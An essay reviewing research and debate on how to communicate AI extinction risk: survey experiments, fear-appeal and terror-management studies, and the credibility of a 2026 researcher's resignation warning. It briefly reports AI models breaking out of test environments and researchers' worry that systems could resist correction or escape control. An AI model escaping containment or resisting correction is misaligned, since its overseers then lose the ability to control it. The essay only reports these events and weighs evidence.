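In June 2023 an editorial in the journal *Nature*, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", called fearmongering about existential risk unconstructive and compared it to a magician's sleight of hand. It also argued that this fearmongering suits technology companies, because an all-powerful machine sounds like a good investment and a hard thing to regulate.

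The editorial claims that extinction is too speculative to deserve serious attention and that discussing it crowds out other harms. The second claim is easier to test. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments that the two political scientists ran in 2024 with 10,800 people in total. They preregistered the experiments, publishing their hypotheses and methods in advance so that they could not pick whichever result looked best. Two of the experiments sampled only Americans, and the third sampled equal numbers of Americans and Britons.

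Participants saw five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms (such as bias and misinformation), or its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the headlines would differ in topic but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

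The headlines about existential risk made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently make people less worried about immediate harms. In the first experiment, concern about AI's capacity for immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 points. The best evidence that existential risk distracts people from immediate harms came from the second experiment, where people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. In the third and largest experiment, such readers rated the impact 0.11 points higher, a difference well within what chance would produce.

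In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, but they rated the impact of the two about equally if they were to happen. This is strange if one of them is the end of humanity. A ten-point scale may leave no room above "very large". Headlines about extinction may also make readers more worried without giving them a much better understanding of how large the harm would be.

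The experiments are good evidence that a person can take on a new worry without dropping an old one. They do not settle whether existential risk displaces other harms where space, time or money is limited. A newspaper's front page holds a few stories, a parliamentary committee has a fixed number of hearings, and a foundation cannot spend the same money on both superintelligence research and studies of bias. *Nature*'s editors were worried about regulation at least as much as about what readers thought. The experiments also measured opinions straight after people had read a few headlines, whereas the critics were complaining about months of coverage. Hoes and Gilardi's article concentrates on whether warnings about extinction distract from immediate harms, so campaigners who lead with jobs can't use it to show that people will still have attention left for extinction.

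The philosopher Huw Price replied to the editorial's claim about evidence within weeks of its publication, in *Nature and the Machines*, written with Matthew Connelly (Price and Connelly, 2023). He gave a fuller reply the next year in *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024). That title is his slogan for the risk-management rule that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. For example, emergency departments admit many people with chest pain who turn out to be fine, because sending home one person with a heart attack is a much worse mistake.

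Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had warned the night before that cold weather could make a seal fail, and managers overruled them. NASA's management claimed to aim for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the real rate at about 1 in 100. Price suggests a far stricter standard for a risk to eight billion people, with a very crude upper limit taken from commercial flying, which has roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights. Even a 1-in-10-million chance of killing everyone amounts to an average of 800 deaths. Someone who is 99% sure that AI could never cause extinction leaves a 1% chance that it could, which is 100,000 times Price's limit.

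This puts the burden of proof on people who want to drop the subject, who have to show that the risk is negligible. Price doubts that *Nature*'s editors had the expertise to do so when scientists as prominent as Stuart Russell disagreed. He considers the obvious objection that the rule would forbid almost anything, because anybody can invent a disaster. He answers that one should listen to people with relevant expertise, and that the probabilities they give for AI are far from tiny. Readers who agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that such probabilities are unreliable will find this answer less reassuring. But doubting the estimates doesn't justify treating the risk as close to zero, as the critics would need to do.

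Price argues against dismissing extinction risk. His argument doesn't show that communicators should put extinction first, and they could accept it and still spend most of their time on bias or jobs. He recommends working on near and distant risks together, as do Brauner and Chan (2023) in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, whose full title adds that this is no reason to stay silent about present harms.

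### Explanation or bait

A message that starts with jobs or children and ends with extinction can use the opening to give people a reason to believe the claim about extinction, or just to keep them listening. Engagious describes its plan as using people's current concerns to gain credibility and then "harness that credibility to introduce catastrophic risks". By itself this is bait, because a speaker who rightly agrees with a parent about the dangers of chatbots for teenagers has given her no evidence that an AI could escape its makers' control.

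A present-day harm can help explain a future one when the two have a common cause and the speaker says what it is. Jobs are a fairly good example. An AI that could do nearly all office work could also do much of the work of building better AI, and researchers worry that people would then lose track of what the systems are doing. Suicides involving chatbots can also help explain a larger risk. A company that trains a system to keep people talking may get behaviour it never wanted, and researchers fear the same kind of mismatch in more powerful systems. An honest speaker would mention that this comparison is limited, because a chatbot that says something terrible to a vulnerable teenager is not pursuing a plan.

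Data centers are a poor example of why AI might be hard to control. People near them may have good reasons to object to the noise or the electricity bills, but neither is evidence about control, and fixing both would not make the chips inside any less risky. Biased hiring software is a better but only partial example. It shows that developers can fail to notice what a system has learned, but not that a system would resist correction.

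The policy that a message asks people to support needs the same check. If a petition wins signatures by describing what a chatbot did to a child, its policy should help children. Testing before release might well do so. Stronger export controls on AI chips, which were also among Engagious' six proposals, would not, whatever their other merits. A campaign can ask for both, but it should give people a separate reason for each.

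Some evidence suggests that campaigners can win support for AI policies without convincing people of catastrophic risks. In Engagious' July groups, people supported all six policies whether or not they worried about those risks, even though the script's case for them had failed with half of the audience. Campaigners who only wanted the policies could have left extinction out. Those who also want people to understand why researchers are worried have to make that case separately, and the account of Hugging Face in August did more to make it than the discussion of jobs, data centers and children had in July.

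## Fear, hope and the sense that something can be done

Many people in Engagious' August groups were horrified by the attack on Hugging Face. A campaigner would want to know whether that horror leads people to support a safety law or to avoid the subject. Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied how people respond to fear, mostly using messages about health. According to *Appeal to fear in health care*, in 1953 Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach described three ways anxious audiences defend themselves. Some stop paying attention, some turn against the speaker, and some forget the message or play down the danger.

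### The extended parallel process model

A fear appeal describes a danger to persuade people to follow the advice that comes with it. The communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992) to explain why some fear appeals work and others fail. She applied it to environmental and technological hazards in *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (1995).

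According to the model, a person who hears a warning first judges how bad the threat would be and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems small or irrelevant, they give the warning no further thought. In 1988 US officials told about 80 million households to test for radon, a radioactive gas that can cause lung cancer. The tests were cheap and simple, but few people responded. Witte attributes this to people underestimating the danger of the gas and assuming their own homes had less of it than average.

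If the threat seems serious, the person then judges whether the recommended response would work (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy). Someone who is worried about skin cancer and trusts sunscreen will wear it. Someone who thinks it is too late for sunscreen will try to reduce the fear instead, by avoiding the subject, denying the danger or deciding that the speaker is manipulating them. Witte calls the point where perceived threat begins to outweigh perceived efficacy the "critical point". In her model, perceived threat determines how strongly people react, and perceived efficacy determines whether they try to reduce the danger or the fear.

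Suppose a listener hears that the companies building advanced AI think it could kill everyone, including her, within ten years, and that they are racing each other to build it. If she finds this far-fetched, she goes back to what she was doing. If she takes it seriously, she wonders what would help. The speaker has not told her, so she relies on what she already believes. She has never influenced a technology company. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended in early October, most American voters said that President Trump and Congress do not take AI risks seriously, and if she agrees, writing to a politician will seem pointless. She sees a large threat and no way to reduce it, so she tries to reduce her fear instead. She may tell herself that the threat is science fiction, decide that the speaker wants attention, or skip the next article about AI.

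Now suppose the speaker adds that the state senate will vote next month on a bill requiring companies to let outsiders test their most powerful models before release, that senators' offices count the calls they get, and that the phone number is on the screen. The threat is the same, but she knows she can make a phone call, and a few hundred calls might affect a close vote. The model predicts that she is more likely to call, or at least to support the bill. It also predicts that if the speaker goes on to say that the bill would not bind foreign companies, and that an AI might escape during the tests, the threat will grow without the remedy improving, and at some point she will give up and go back to managing her fear.

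The model fits politics less well than health. Sunscreen protects the person who wears it, but calling a senator protects nobody unless other people call too, so listeners' sense of efficacy depends largely on whether they expect others to act. Witte also sorts hazards by how dreaded and unfamiliar they are. Nuclear accidents score high on both, as an AI catastrophe surely would, and she expects people to respond to such hazards by controlling their fear. For people who live beside a reactor, her examples of this response are denying the danger, ignoring the reactor and "angry protests", though an anti-nuclear campaigner would count the protests as a success.

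Frightened people may want to know more than how likely an accident is. After the Chernobyl disaster, European governments tried to reassure the public that their own reactors were safe. In a poll near two French nuclear stations, 11% of people wanted information about the risk of an accident, 40% wanted to know how the authorities would protect them if one happened, and 43% wanted to know about preventing accidents and the effects of radiation.

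### Whether frightening people works

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 127 articles, covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Each study compared people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a less frightening one or none at all. The frightening messages moved people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour towards the recommended position by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. This means the typical person who saw a frightening message ended up closer to its advice than about 61% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if the messages had no effect.

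Messages that told people they could carry out the advice, or that it would work, had an average effect of 0.43. Messages without such a statement still had a positive average effect, of 0.21. This supports a weak version of Witte's idea but contradicts the strong version, in which a threat without a remedy does harm. ORAU's *Extended Parallel Processing Model (EPPM)*, a guide for health communicators, still warns that messages that don't explain how to reduce a risk "can backfire". Fear appeals did backfire in some studies, but Tannenbaum and colleagues found no type of message, advice or audience for which they did so on average.

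The 0.43 and 0.21 figures come mostly from different studies, which also differed in other ways. A few studies varied efficacy information within one experiment. In Norman Wong and Joseph Cappella's 2009 experiment on smokers, the frightening message had no effect with weak efficacy information (−0.01) and a large effect with strong efficacy information (0.81). Each comparison included about 280 people.

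In the 21 samples where researchers tested at least three levels of fear, the most frightening message did no better or worse than the middle one. The estimate is imprecise, but a speaker who has already made AI sound dangerous probably gains little by making it sound more so. Fear appeals also worked better when they asked for a one-time action, such as getting a vaccination (0.43), than for a repeated one, such as exercising (0.21). By analogy, an AI campaign might do better to ask for one phone call than for a lasting commitment.

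These results come mainly from health research, where the danger is familiar and the advice protects the person who follows it. Only 13 of the 248 samples concerned the environment or society, and their average effect was 0.24. The average participant was about 23 years old. Most studies also measured attitudes or intentions, which are easier to change than behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one study measured whether people got vaccinated, and it found that the frightening version of a flipchart about tetanus made no difference. In Medical Xpress' *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes, behaviors after all* (2015), Dolores Albarracín, one of Tannenbaum's co-authors, advised against relying on fear alone. She expected that teaching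 people the skills to change would usually work better.

### Gloom about the climate

Climate change is a closer comparison, because no individual can prevent it. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested 11 kinds of message or exercise on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One was a "doom and gloom" account of the consequences of climate change, and a control group read a passage of literature. All participants then reported their beliefs, the policies they supported, and whether they would share a climate fact on social media. They could also do up to eight pages of a dull number-sorting task, and the researchers paid to plant a tree for each page completed.

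Of the 11 messages, the gloomy one did the most to make people willing to share, raising willingness by 12.1% over the control group. But people who read it planted fewer trees, and it seemed to reduce support for climate policy among those who had started with low or moderate belief in climate change. A study that measured only sharing would have judged it the most effective message.

Vlasceanu and colleagues give two possible reasons why some exercises reduced tree planting. One is that these exercises took the longest, so people may have run out of patience. When the researchers adjusted for time, five other exercises increased planting, but some of the negative effects remained. The other is that a vivid account of a huge problem may make planting one tree seem futile, which is close to what Witte would predict. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

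Another of the 11 interventions gave examples of collective action that had worked. It increased policy support among people who believed at least modestly in climate change, but not among sceptics. Having people write a letter for a child to read in the future, about what they were doing for the climate, raised policy support by 2.6% and worked for almost everyone. The average effects on belief and policy support were all about this small or smaller.

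Receiving a letter may do less than writing one. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which American parents received personalised letters about the climate, written by AI as if from the future. The letters increased empathy, but the experiment found no consistent evidence that they changed behaviour.

The sharing result may help to explain what happened in September 2026. Coxon's resignation post passed 150 million views within two days (Forlini, 2026, *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*), but the polls had hardly moved a few weeks later. A frightening message can evidently spread widely without changing many minds, although many of the people who shared this one probably already agreed with it.

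### Whether people shut out reminders of death

Trippenbach and colleagues give a different reason for avoiding extinction messages, based on terror management theory, which psychologists developed in the 1980s. According to the theory, people control their anxiety about dying by holding on to their self-esteem and the values of their culture, and they hold on more tightly when something reminds them of death. The researchers infer that a message such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" attracts attention, but that most people who hear it then dismiss it.

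In response to readers whom such warnings did persuade, they suggest that people in the AI safety community are unusual and that much of the population "may be constitutionally incapable" of engaging with the message. This makes the claim hard to refute, since anyone who takes extinction seriously can be treated as an exception.

The claim is true only if a warning makes people think about death, these thoughts make them defensive, and they defend themselves by rejecting the warning. The first of these conditions has good support. Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, ran an experiment with about 3,400 people in 22 laboratories in 11 countries. Some wrote about their own death and others about dental pain. They then did word puzzles, such as completing "COFF_ _", which could be "coffee" or "coffin". Those who had written about death produced more death-related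 words. The effect was stronger straight away than after a delay, although many terror management researchers assume that people first suppress thoughts of death, which then return later. *Implications of the Death-Thought-Suppression-and-Rebound Assumption* treats this as a serious problem for the theory.

The idea that thinking about death makes people defend their own culture has done badly in large tests. In a well-known 1994 experiment, Americans who had thought about their own death more strongly preferred the writer of a pro-American essay to the writer of an anti-American one. Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff (2019) repeated the experiment in *Many Labs 4*, with more than 2,200 people in 21 American laboratories. About half of the laboratories followed a procedure developed with several of the original authors, and the others designed their own from the published article. Neither group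 reproduced the result. One of the original authors had objected to the timing, because the experiments ran from September 2016 to May 2017, around Donald Trump's first election. *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* reports further failures with 101 Norwegians and 784 Americans.

Hundreds of experiments have supported the theory, but most were small. Chen, Benjamin and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the terror of publication bias*, reviewed between 643 and 825 studies and concluded that some of the effects are real and many may be spurious. They recommend that future researchers expect an effect of about 0.37 standard deviations (a correlation of 0.18). The average past study had about 28 people in each group. With groups that small, a real effect of 0.37 would reach statistical significance only about a quarter of the time, so a long run of successes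 suggests that many failures went unpublished. *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025), a Replication Index blog post by a critic of the field, analysed the same data and found no credible evidence for the theory apart from 15 studies with unusually strong results.

Studies of fear appeals test the third more directly, because 89 of the samples in Tannenbaum's review used messages that mentioned death. When measured the same day, those messages had a somewhat smaller effect than others (0.16 against 0.34), but the margins of error overlapped and the gap did not persist in later measurements. Their average effect was still positive, so people did not generally reject them.

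The closest evidence about AI also counts against the claim. After Soares's talk at Harvard, the audience's median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70%, and 96% of those who answered afterwards agreed that the risk should be a global priority. Kestin and Soares also found that people became more confident in their estimates, and that those whose estimates rose most tended to gain the most confidence. However, people who avoid the subject of extinction are unlikely to attend a talk about it.

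Extinction messages may still be poor at mobilising people, as respondents to the Seismic survey implied by ranking them last. But people's sense that they can do nothing is a better supported explanation than fear of death. Theusch, the truck driver, talked readily about killer robots and then said there was nothing he could do to control them. If people can't bear to think about extinction, campaigners should talk about something else, but if they don't see what they could do about it, campaigners can keep the subject and suggest something to do.

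### Distress and hope

Even a warning that persuades people can hurt them. The largest study of distress about the future, published in 2021 by Caroline Hickman and colleagues, surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries about climate change. It found that 59% were very or extremely worried, more than 45% said their feelings about climate change affected their daily lives, and 56% agreed that "humanity is doomed". Distress was greater among those who thought their governments were failing them. The survey can't show how much of this distress came from warnings rather than from heatwaves, floods or the governments themselves.

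There is much less research on distress about AI. Polls measure concern, not symptoms of distress such as trouble sleeping. Forlini writes that posts like Coxon's leave the public "unsettled, anxious, and unsure what to do next", but she presents this as her impression as a reporter. Rare harm could still affect many people if the audience is large. If ten million people read a warning and it seriously distressed one in a thousand, that would be 10,000 people. Even an accurate estimate can badly upset someone, which is a reason for speakers to take care in how they give a warning, but only a weak reason to withhold a true one.

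People who are warned of a threat but not told what they can do about it may also find their own response. The British adults who told Opinium that the warnings had put them off AI may have been avoiding the subject, as Witte's model predicts. They may equally have turned away from AI because that was the only response that seemed within their power.

The usual remedy is hope, but that can mean at least two things, that AI will bring great benefits or that people can manage its dangers. When Moreira and colleagues asked 330 Americans what they hoped for from AI, the most common answers were better services such as medicine (74 mentions) and help with repetitive tasks (65). Keeping AI under control was not among the hopes that at least ten people mentioned, although 49 answers expressed fear that it would become uncontrollable. Promising new medicines after a warning offers some comfort, but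 it doesn't give people a reason to think that anyone can prevent the disaster.

The source of hope matters too. In studies of young Swedes published in 2012, the psychologist Maria Ojala found that those whose hope about climate change came from trust in their own and other people's efforts were more likely to act in environmentally friendly ways, while those who kept up hope by playing down the problem were less likely to. Her surveys show an association, so the behaviour might have produced the hope.

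Nobody seems to have published an experiment that compares hopeful and frightening messages about AI risk. A useful one would randomly give people a mild or severe account of the danger, with or without a realistic action they could take, then measure their estimates of the risk, their distress and, some weeks later, whether they had taken the action. It would need about 325 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.22 standard deviations, which is what Tannenbaum and colleagues found between messages with and without an efficacy statement.

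### What campaigners advise

The Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that organised the 2023 statement on extinction, advises speakers in *How to discuss AI Risks* to begin with shared values, use plain words, listen first and mention real incidents. The guide says that speakers who offer no source of hope will predictably leave people hopeless. PauseAI's *Communication Strategy*, written for volunteers campaigning to halt development of the most powerful AI, similarly claims that dread "makes us not act". It tells volunteers to inspire hope by explaining that advanced AI is not inevitable, that countries have banned technologies before, and that the public supports a pause.

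The experiments support the recommendation more strongly than the reason given for it. Adding a response that people believe in roughly doubles the average effect of a fear appeal. But frightening messages without one still moved people a little in the recommended direction, so fear alone is less certain to cause hopelessness and inaction than either organisation suggests. Both organisations could also separate the two parts of efficacy more clearly, which are the belief that a response would work and the belief that one can carry it out. PauseAI's precedents are reasons to think that a ban could work, while the Center for AI Safety's suggestion of writing to a representative is something a listener can do. Listeners need both, because they may believe that a treaty is possible without knowing how to help, or know how to write a letter but think it useless.

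PauseAI also wants individuals to feel responsible, and tells its readers that "there are no adults in the room right now". This is riskier, because Vlasceanu and colleagues cite research in which presenting climate change as a problem for individuals made people feel helpless. Telling a nurse or a truck driver that the outcome depends on them makes the threat feel greater without giving them any more power over it. The approach may suit volunteers who have already joined, since they can act on the feeling through meetings and petitions.

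PauseAI encourages volunteers to show fear and anger, on the theory that seeing emotions gives others permission to feel them. No experiment discussed here tested the effect of a speaker's own emotions. The closest evidence is that gloomy content spreads well and that adding more fear makes a message little more persuasive.

Hopeful messages also have to be accurate. The Center for AI Safety tells speakers to mention that the US AI Safety Institute tests major models before release, but the government renamed the institute in 2025 and dropped "safety" from its title. An audience that checks the claim may trust the rest of the message less. Exaggerating what people can do is as misleading as exaggerating the danger, and it is more tempting to excuse because it makes people feel better. An honest speaker can say that a phone call has a small chance of affecting a bill and that the bill would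 reduce only part of the risk. Witte's model implies that such a modest claim will persuade fewer people than a confident one.

### A warning without a remedy

Forlini mainly faults Coxon for not telling the public what to do. A friend who covers arts and culture for a local news outlet asked her about "the impending AI apocalypse and what to do about it", and she found no answer in his post. He proposed no legislation and named no project that someone could shut down. She concludes that without more information he is "more likely to create anxiety than change".

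The post's request was addressed to his former colleagues. He urged researchers at AI companies to consider whether they wanted to train a superintelligence without a rigorous understanding of its mind, and to use the moment to call for different conditions. Someone who works at Anthropic can refuse a project or speak out. But the post was viewed 150 million times, and it warned most of those readers of a threat without suggesting anything they could do about it. Other people on social media told the public to call their legislators.

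The reply to Forlini is that a warning can be true and worth giving without a remedy. A geologist who learns that a volcano is about to erupt should say so even if she has no evacuation plan, because nobody will make one until they know. A rule that only people with solutions may speak would favour warnings about dangers that are easy to solve, and would push everyone else to invent solutions. It would also silence many of the employees who are best placed to notice a problem, since knowing how to train a model doesn't qualify anyone to draft a law. PauseAI takes a related position when it rejects "tactical self-censorship", in which organisations hide how worried they are to protect their credibility.

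Forlini accepts part of this. She thinks the post was valuable because it may help other insiders speak, and she disagrees with critics who say it did more harm than good. Her objection is strongest if Coxon wanted to prompt political action, because the evidence on efficacy suggests that he left out something useful for that purpose. It is weaker if he only wanted the public to know what people inside the companies believe, because a danger can be real even if he offers no remedy.

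A speaker without a remedy can still answer the question Forlini's friend asked. They can say that nobody knows of a sufficient solution, name the main proposals and who could adopt them, and say which one, if any, they support. This takes a few sentences and avoids giving false comfort or the impression that nobody is working on the problem.

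## Who delivers the warning

Before Coxon, many better-known people had warned that AI could kill everyone. Most listeners can't check an argument about superintelligence themselves, so they judge the person making it. Much of the dispute after Coxon's post was about him.

### What makes a speaker credible

Psychologists usually divide credibility into competence, meaning the speaker is in a position to know, and honesty, meaning they will say what they know. In a 1951 experiment at Yale, Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students identical articles under different names. Some students read that an article on atomic submarines came from the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and others that it came from the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Across four topics, the net share of students who moved towards an article's position was about 23% for trusted sources and 7% for untrusted ones. Four weeks later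 the gap had gone, apparently because students remembered the argument better than its source.

Listeners also ask whether the speaker shares their interests or stands to gain at their expense. In 1966 Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams gave students an argument about the powers of the courts, supposedly from either a prosecutor or a convicted criminal. The criminal persuaded few people that courts should have less power, but when he argued that they should have more, he was about as persuasive as the prosecutor. Someone who gives up money or a job to speak gains credibility in a similar way.

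Doctors could warn about cigarettes without working for tobacco companies because they could study smokers. AI companies, however, work with their strongest models for weeks before anyone else sees them, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out. Their employees therefore know things that academics don't, but many also own shares in the company. Someone who has just resigned seems to offer both knowledge and independence, at least until their knowledge goes out of date. Amrith Ramkumar, the Wall Street Journal reporter who interviewed Coxon before he posted his warning, said in PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026) that it got public attention mainly because Coxon was leaving the industry.

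### Coxon's resignation

On the evening of 8 September 2026, Coxon, 27, posted seven messages on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He wrote that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake for civilisation. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but that they were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as careful (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He added that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that senior people express more fear in private than to the press.

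His complaint was narrower than the phrase "gambling with our lives" suggests. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that he thought the companies' safety work could not withstand the pressure to compete, though he did not call it fake. He also thought private companies should not decide alone whether to develop such systems. He told Axios' *Scoop* that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but he worried about what it would do later.

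The next day Hubinger, whose job is to make Anthropic's models pursue the goals their makers intend, replied that Coxon was correct. He gave his estimate of more than 10% and wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. He also wrote that the risk from present models was low, which got much less attention. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. The blogger paddo (2026) reports in *I Agree With Jacob* that within days the chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and that the thread had 169 million views by 13 September.

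These replies confirmed one of Coxon's claims much better than the other. He and Hubinger know first-hand what people at Anthropic believe and are probably among the best witnesses to it. Nobody has experience of superintelligence, though. Three years of working on pretraining may have given Coxon a good sense of how quickly models improve, but it does not make him an authority on whether a far more capable system would turn on people.

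Coxon told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that shares vest after six, so he lost all of his Anthropic equity by leaving. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, so even a small holding might have been worth a lot. He still owns equity in OpenAI, but he had just called OpenAI reckless and suggested that the world might need a temporary ban on improving AI models. A ban would probably lower the value of those shares.

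A warning or a sacrifice is stronger evidence that a person believes in a danger when someone who doesn't believe in it would be less likely to do the same. Suppose a chief executive who believes in the danger would warn the public half the time, and one who doesn't would do so a quarter of the time, because a dangerous product sounds powerful. His warning then doubles the odds that he believes in the danger. If a researcher who didn't believe in it would be twenty times less likely to resign and give up her shares than one who did, her resignation multiplies the odds that she does by twenty. Neither number measures whether the danger is real, since sincere people can be wrong.

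One resignation also doesn't show that a fear is common, because among thousands of employees somebody will probably quit in alarm. The replies from Coxon's colleagues are better evidence of how common the fear is, and so is a July 2026 open letter in which more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support ways of slowing AI development.

### Staged or sincere

The Daily Wire, a conservative American outlet, called the episode "an op". The Wall Street Journal published its interview less than 20 minutes before Coxon posted. Within another 15 minutes, officers of three groups that campaign on AI had shared the post. All three groups or their affiliates receive money on the advice of a fund linked to Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. The Daily Wire also noted that Democrats took up the cause within hours, and it suspected Anthropic of seeking regulation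 that would hold back its competitors. It still thought people should take the concerns themselves seriously.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks Coxon was sincere. He calls the launch "opportunistic media coordination" and suspects that Coxon told advocacy groups about it in advance and asked them to promote it, which he says is normal. He thinks nobody involved expected the post to reach so many people. On Fox News, Coxon denied coordinating with any third party.

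Even if Lambert is right about the advance notice, planning is weak evidence of motive. Someone running a marketing stunt would arrange an exclusive interview and warn his allies, but so would someone who believed humanity was in danger and wanted people to hear about it. Tallinn's funding is similarly ambiguous, since an investor who pays for campaigns to restrict AI companies may be trying to handicap rivals, or he may care more about the risk than his returns.

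Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, thought it was easy to get caught up in a "doom loop" and said the free market, industry cooperation and work with government could reduce the harms. Gary Marcus said he took cyberattacks and disinformation seriously but knew of no realistic way AI would kill everyone. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports both reactions. Marcus's objection is more useful because it is about the claim and would apply equally if Coxon had nothing to gain or lose.

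### Hinton, the 2023 statement and what had changed

When Hinton left Google in May 2023, he told The New York Times that he had once thought general AI was decades away but no longer did. He was 75 and had helped invent the methods behind modern AI, so his competence was much less open to question than Coxon's. He was also gentler on his former employer, which he thought had behaved responsibly. He said he had left so that he could discuss the dangers without considering the effect on Google.

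Later that month the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction, a 22-word sentence with no probability, date or policy. This allowed people who disagreed about nearly everything else to sign it, including Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The signatures showed the public that concern about extinction extended beyond the fringes of the field. They didn't show how likely any signatory thought extinction was, and the inclusion of company heads made the statement easy to criticize.

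Coxon's thread had 28 times the views of Jan Leike's resignation post in May 2024. Leike accused OpenAI of putting "shiny products" ahead of safety, and his post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma, who quit Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 and warned that "the world is in peril", reached about a million views in two days. Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference to a backlash against data centers that had barely begun in 2023. By September 2026, 77% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey were worried about rising electricity rates, and the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania had moved to restrict new data centers.

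This can't be the whole explanation. Lichtenberg himself dates the turn in opinion on data centers to February and March 2026, just when Sharma resigned to little notice. Between his resignation and Coxon's, Hugging Face was attacked, and OpenAI and Anthropic announced within about a week of each other that their models had broken out of test environments (Huamani, 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*). The day before Coxon posted, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, warned that the world was unprepared for the speed of AI progress. No such run of events preceded Sharma's resignation, and neither he nor Leike had a senior colleague who publicly gave a number.

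Chance may also have played a part. Lichtenberg cites the "availability cascade", a concept from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in which repetition makes a claim seem more plausible, whether or not it is true. An early repost from an influential account can start one. The size of Coxon's audience is therefore no reason to believe him more than Sharma or Hinton.

### The marketing accusation

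Critics who call the warnings marketing usually mean that they make the product sound powerful, which attracts customers and investors. Some also allege regulatory capture, in which companies frighten governments into adopting rules that hurt their competitors. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a capture strategy "based on fear-mongering".

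People with nothing to sell also give these warnings, which suggests the warnings are not only marketing. AI Impacts surveyed machine learning researchers in 2022, some months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and according to Nolan the typical respondent already saw a 5% chance of human extinction or something similarly severe. Hinton gave up his job to warn people, and Bengio has spent his career mostly in universities.

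We would also expect company staff to sound more worried in public than in private. Coxon describes the opposite, but we have only his account. The senior employees whom Marks calls the most worried probably own the most shares.

If the warnings were marketing, they should also help the business, or stop once they hurt it. Kantrowitz argues in Big Technology that if they are marketing, they are "a massive failure", because they could lead to pauses in data center construction just when the companies need growth to justify their valuations. Sacks called for a pause to Anthropic's share offering until someone had investigated Coxon's claims. OpenAI has postponed its own offering, although its timetable had already begun to slip. Warnings can also hurt a company politically. Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* (2025) reported that a week after Sacks's accusation in October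 2025, Amodei published a list of ways in which Anthropic agreed with the Trump administration. None of this proves sincerity, since marketing can fail, but Amodei had been giving such warnings for years, and a company that cared only about sales would probably have changed course.

One way to test for regulatory capture is to look at the rules companies ask for. According to 404 Media, Anthropic supported SB 53, a California AI safety law, only once it exempted all but the biggest AI developers. A company trying to use the law against small rivals would have wanted it to cover them. But Anthropic may still prefer rules that it already follows and that its large competitors would find harder to follow.

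The accusation of marketing is more convincing for warnings about particular products. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was so good at finding security flaws that it would let only selected customers use it. Fortune (2026) reports that some experts wondered whether this was a marketing ploy, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it "fear-based marketing", though OpenAI soon released a restricted security tool of its own. Calling a tool too dangerous for the public makes it sound effective to a bank worried about hackers, but warning that a later model might kill the bank's customers has no such appeal.

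Companies can also choose which dangers to talk about, even when their warnings are sincere. Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, told Kokal in *'AI doomers' and which risks they choose to highlight* that it is very hard for outsiders to tell how much of the warnings is real and how much is hype. She suspects that companies may prefer talking about catastrophe to talking about surveillance, environmental damage or the poorly paid workers in other countries who help train the models.

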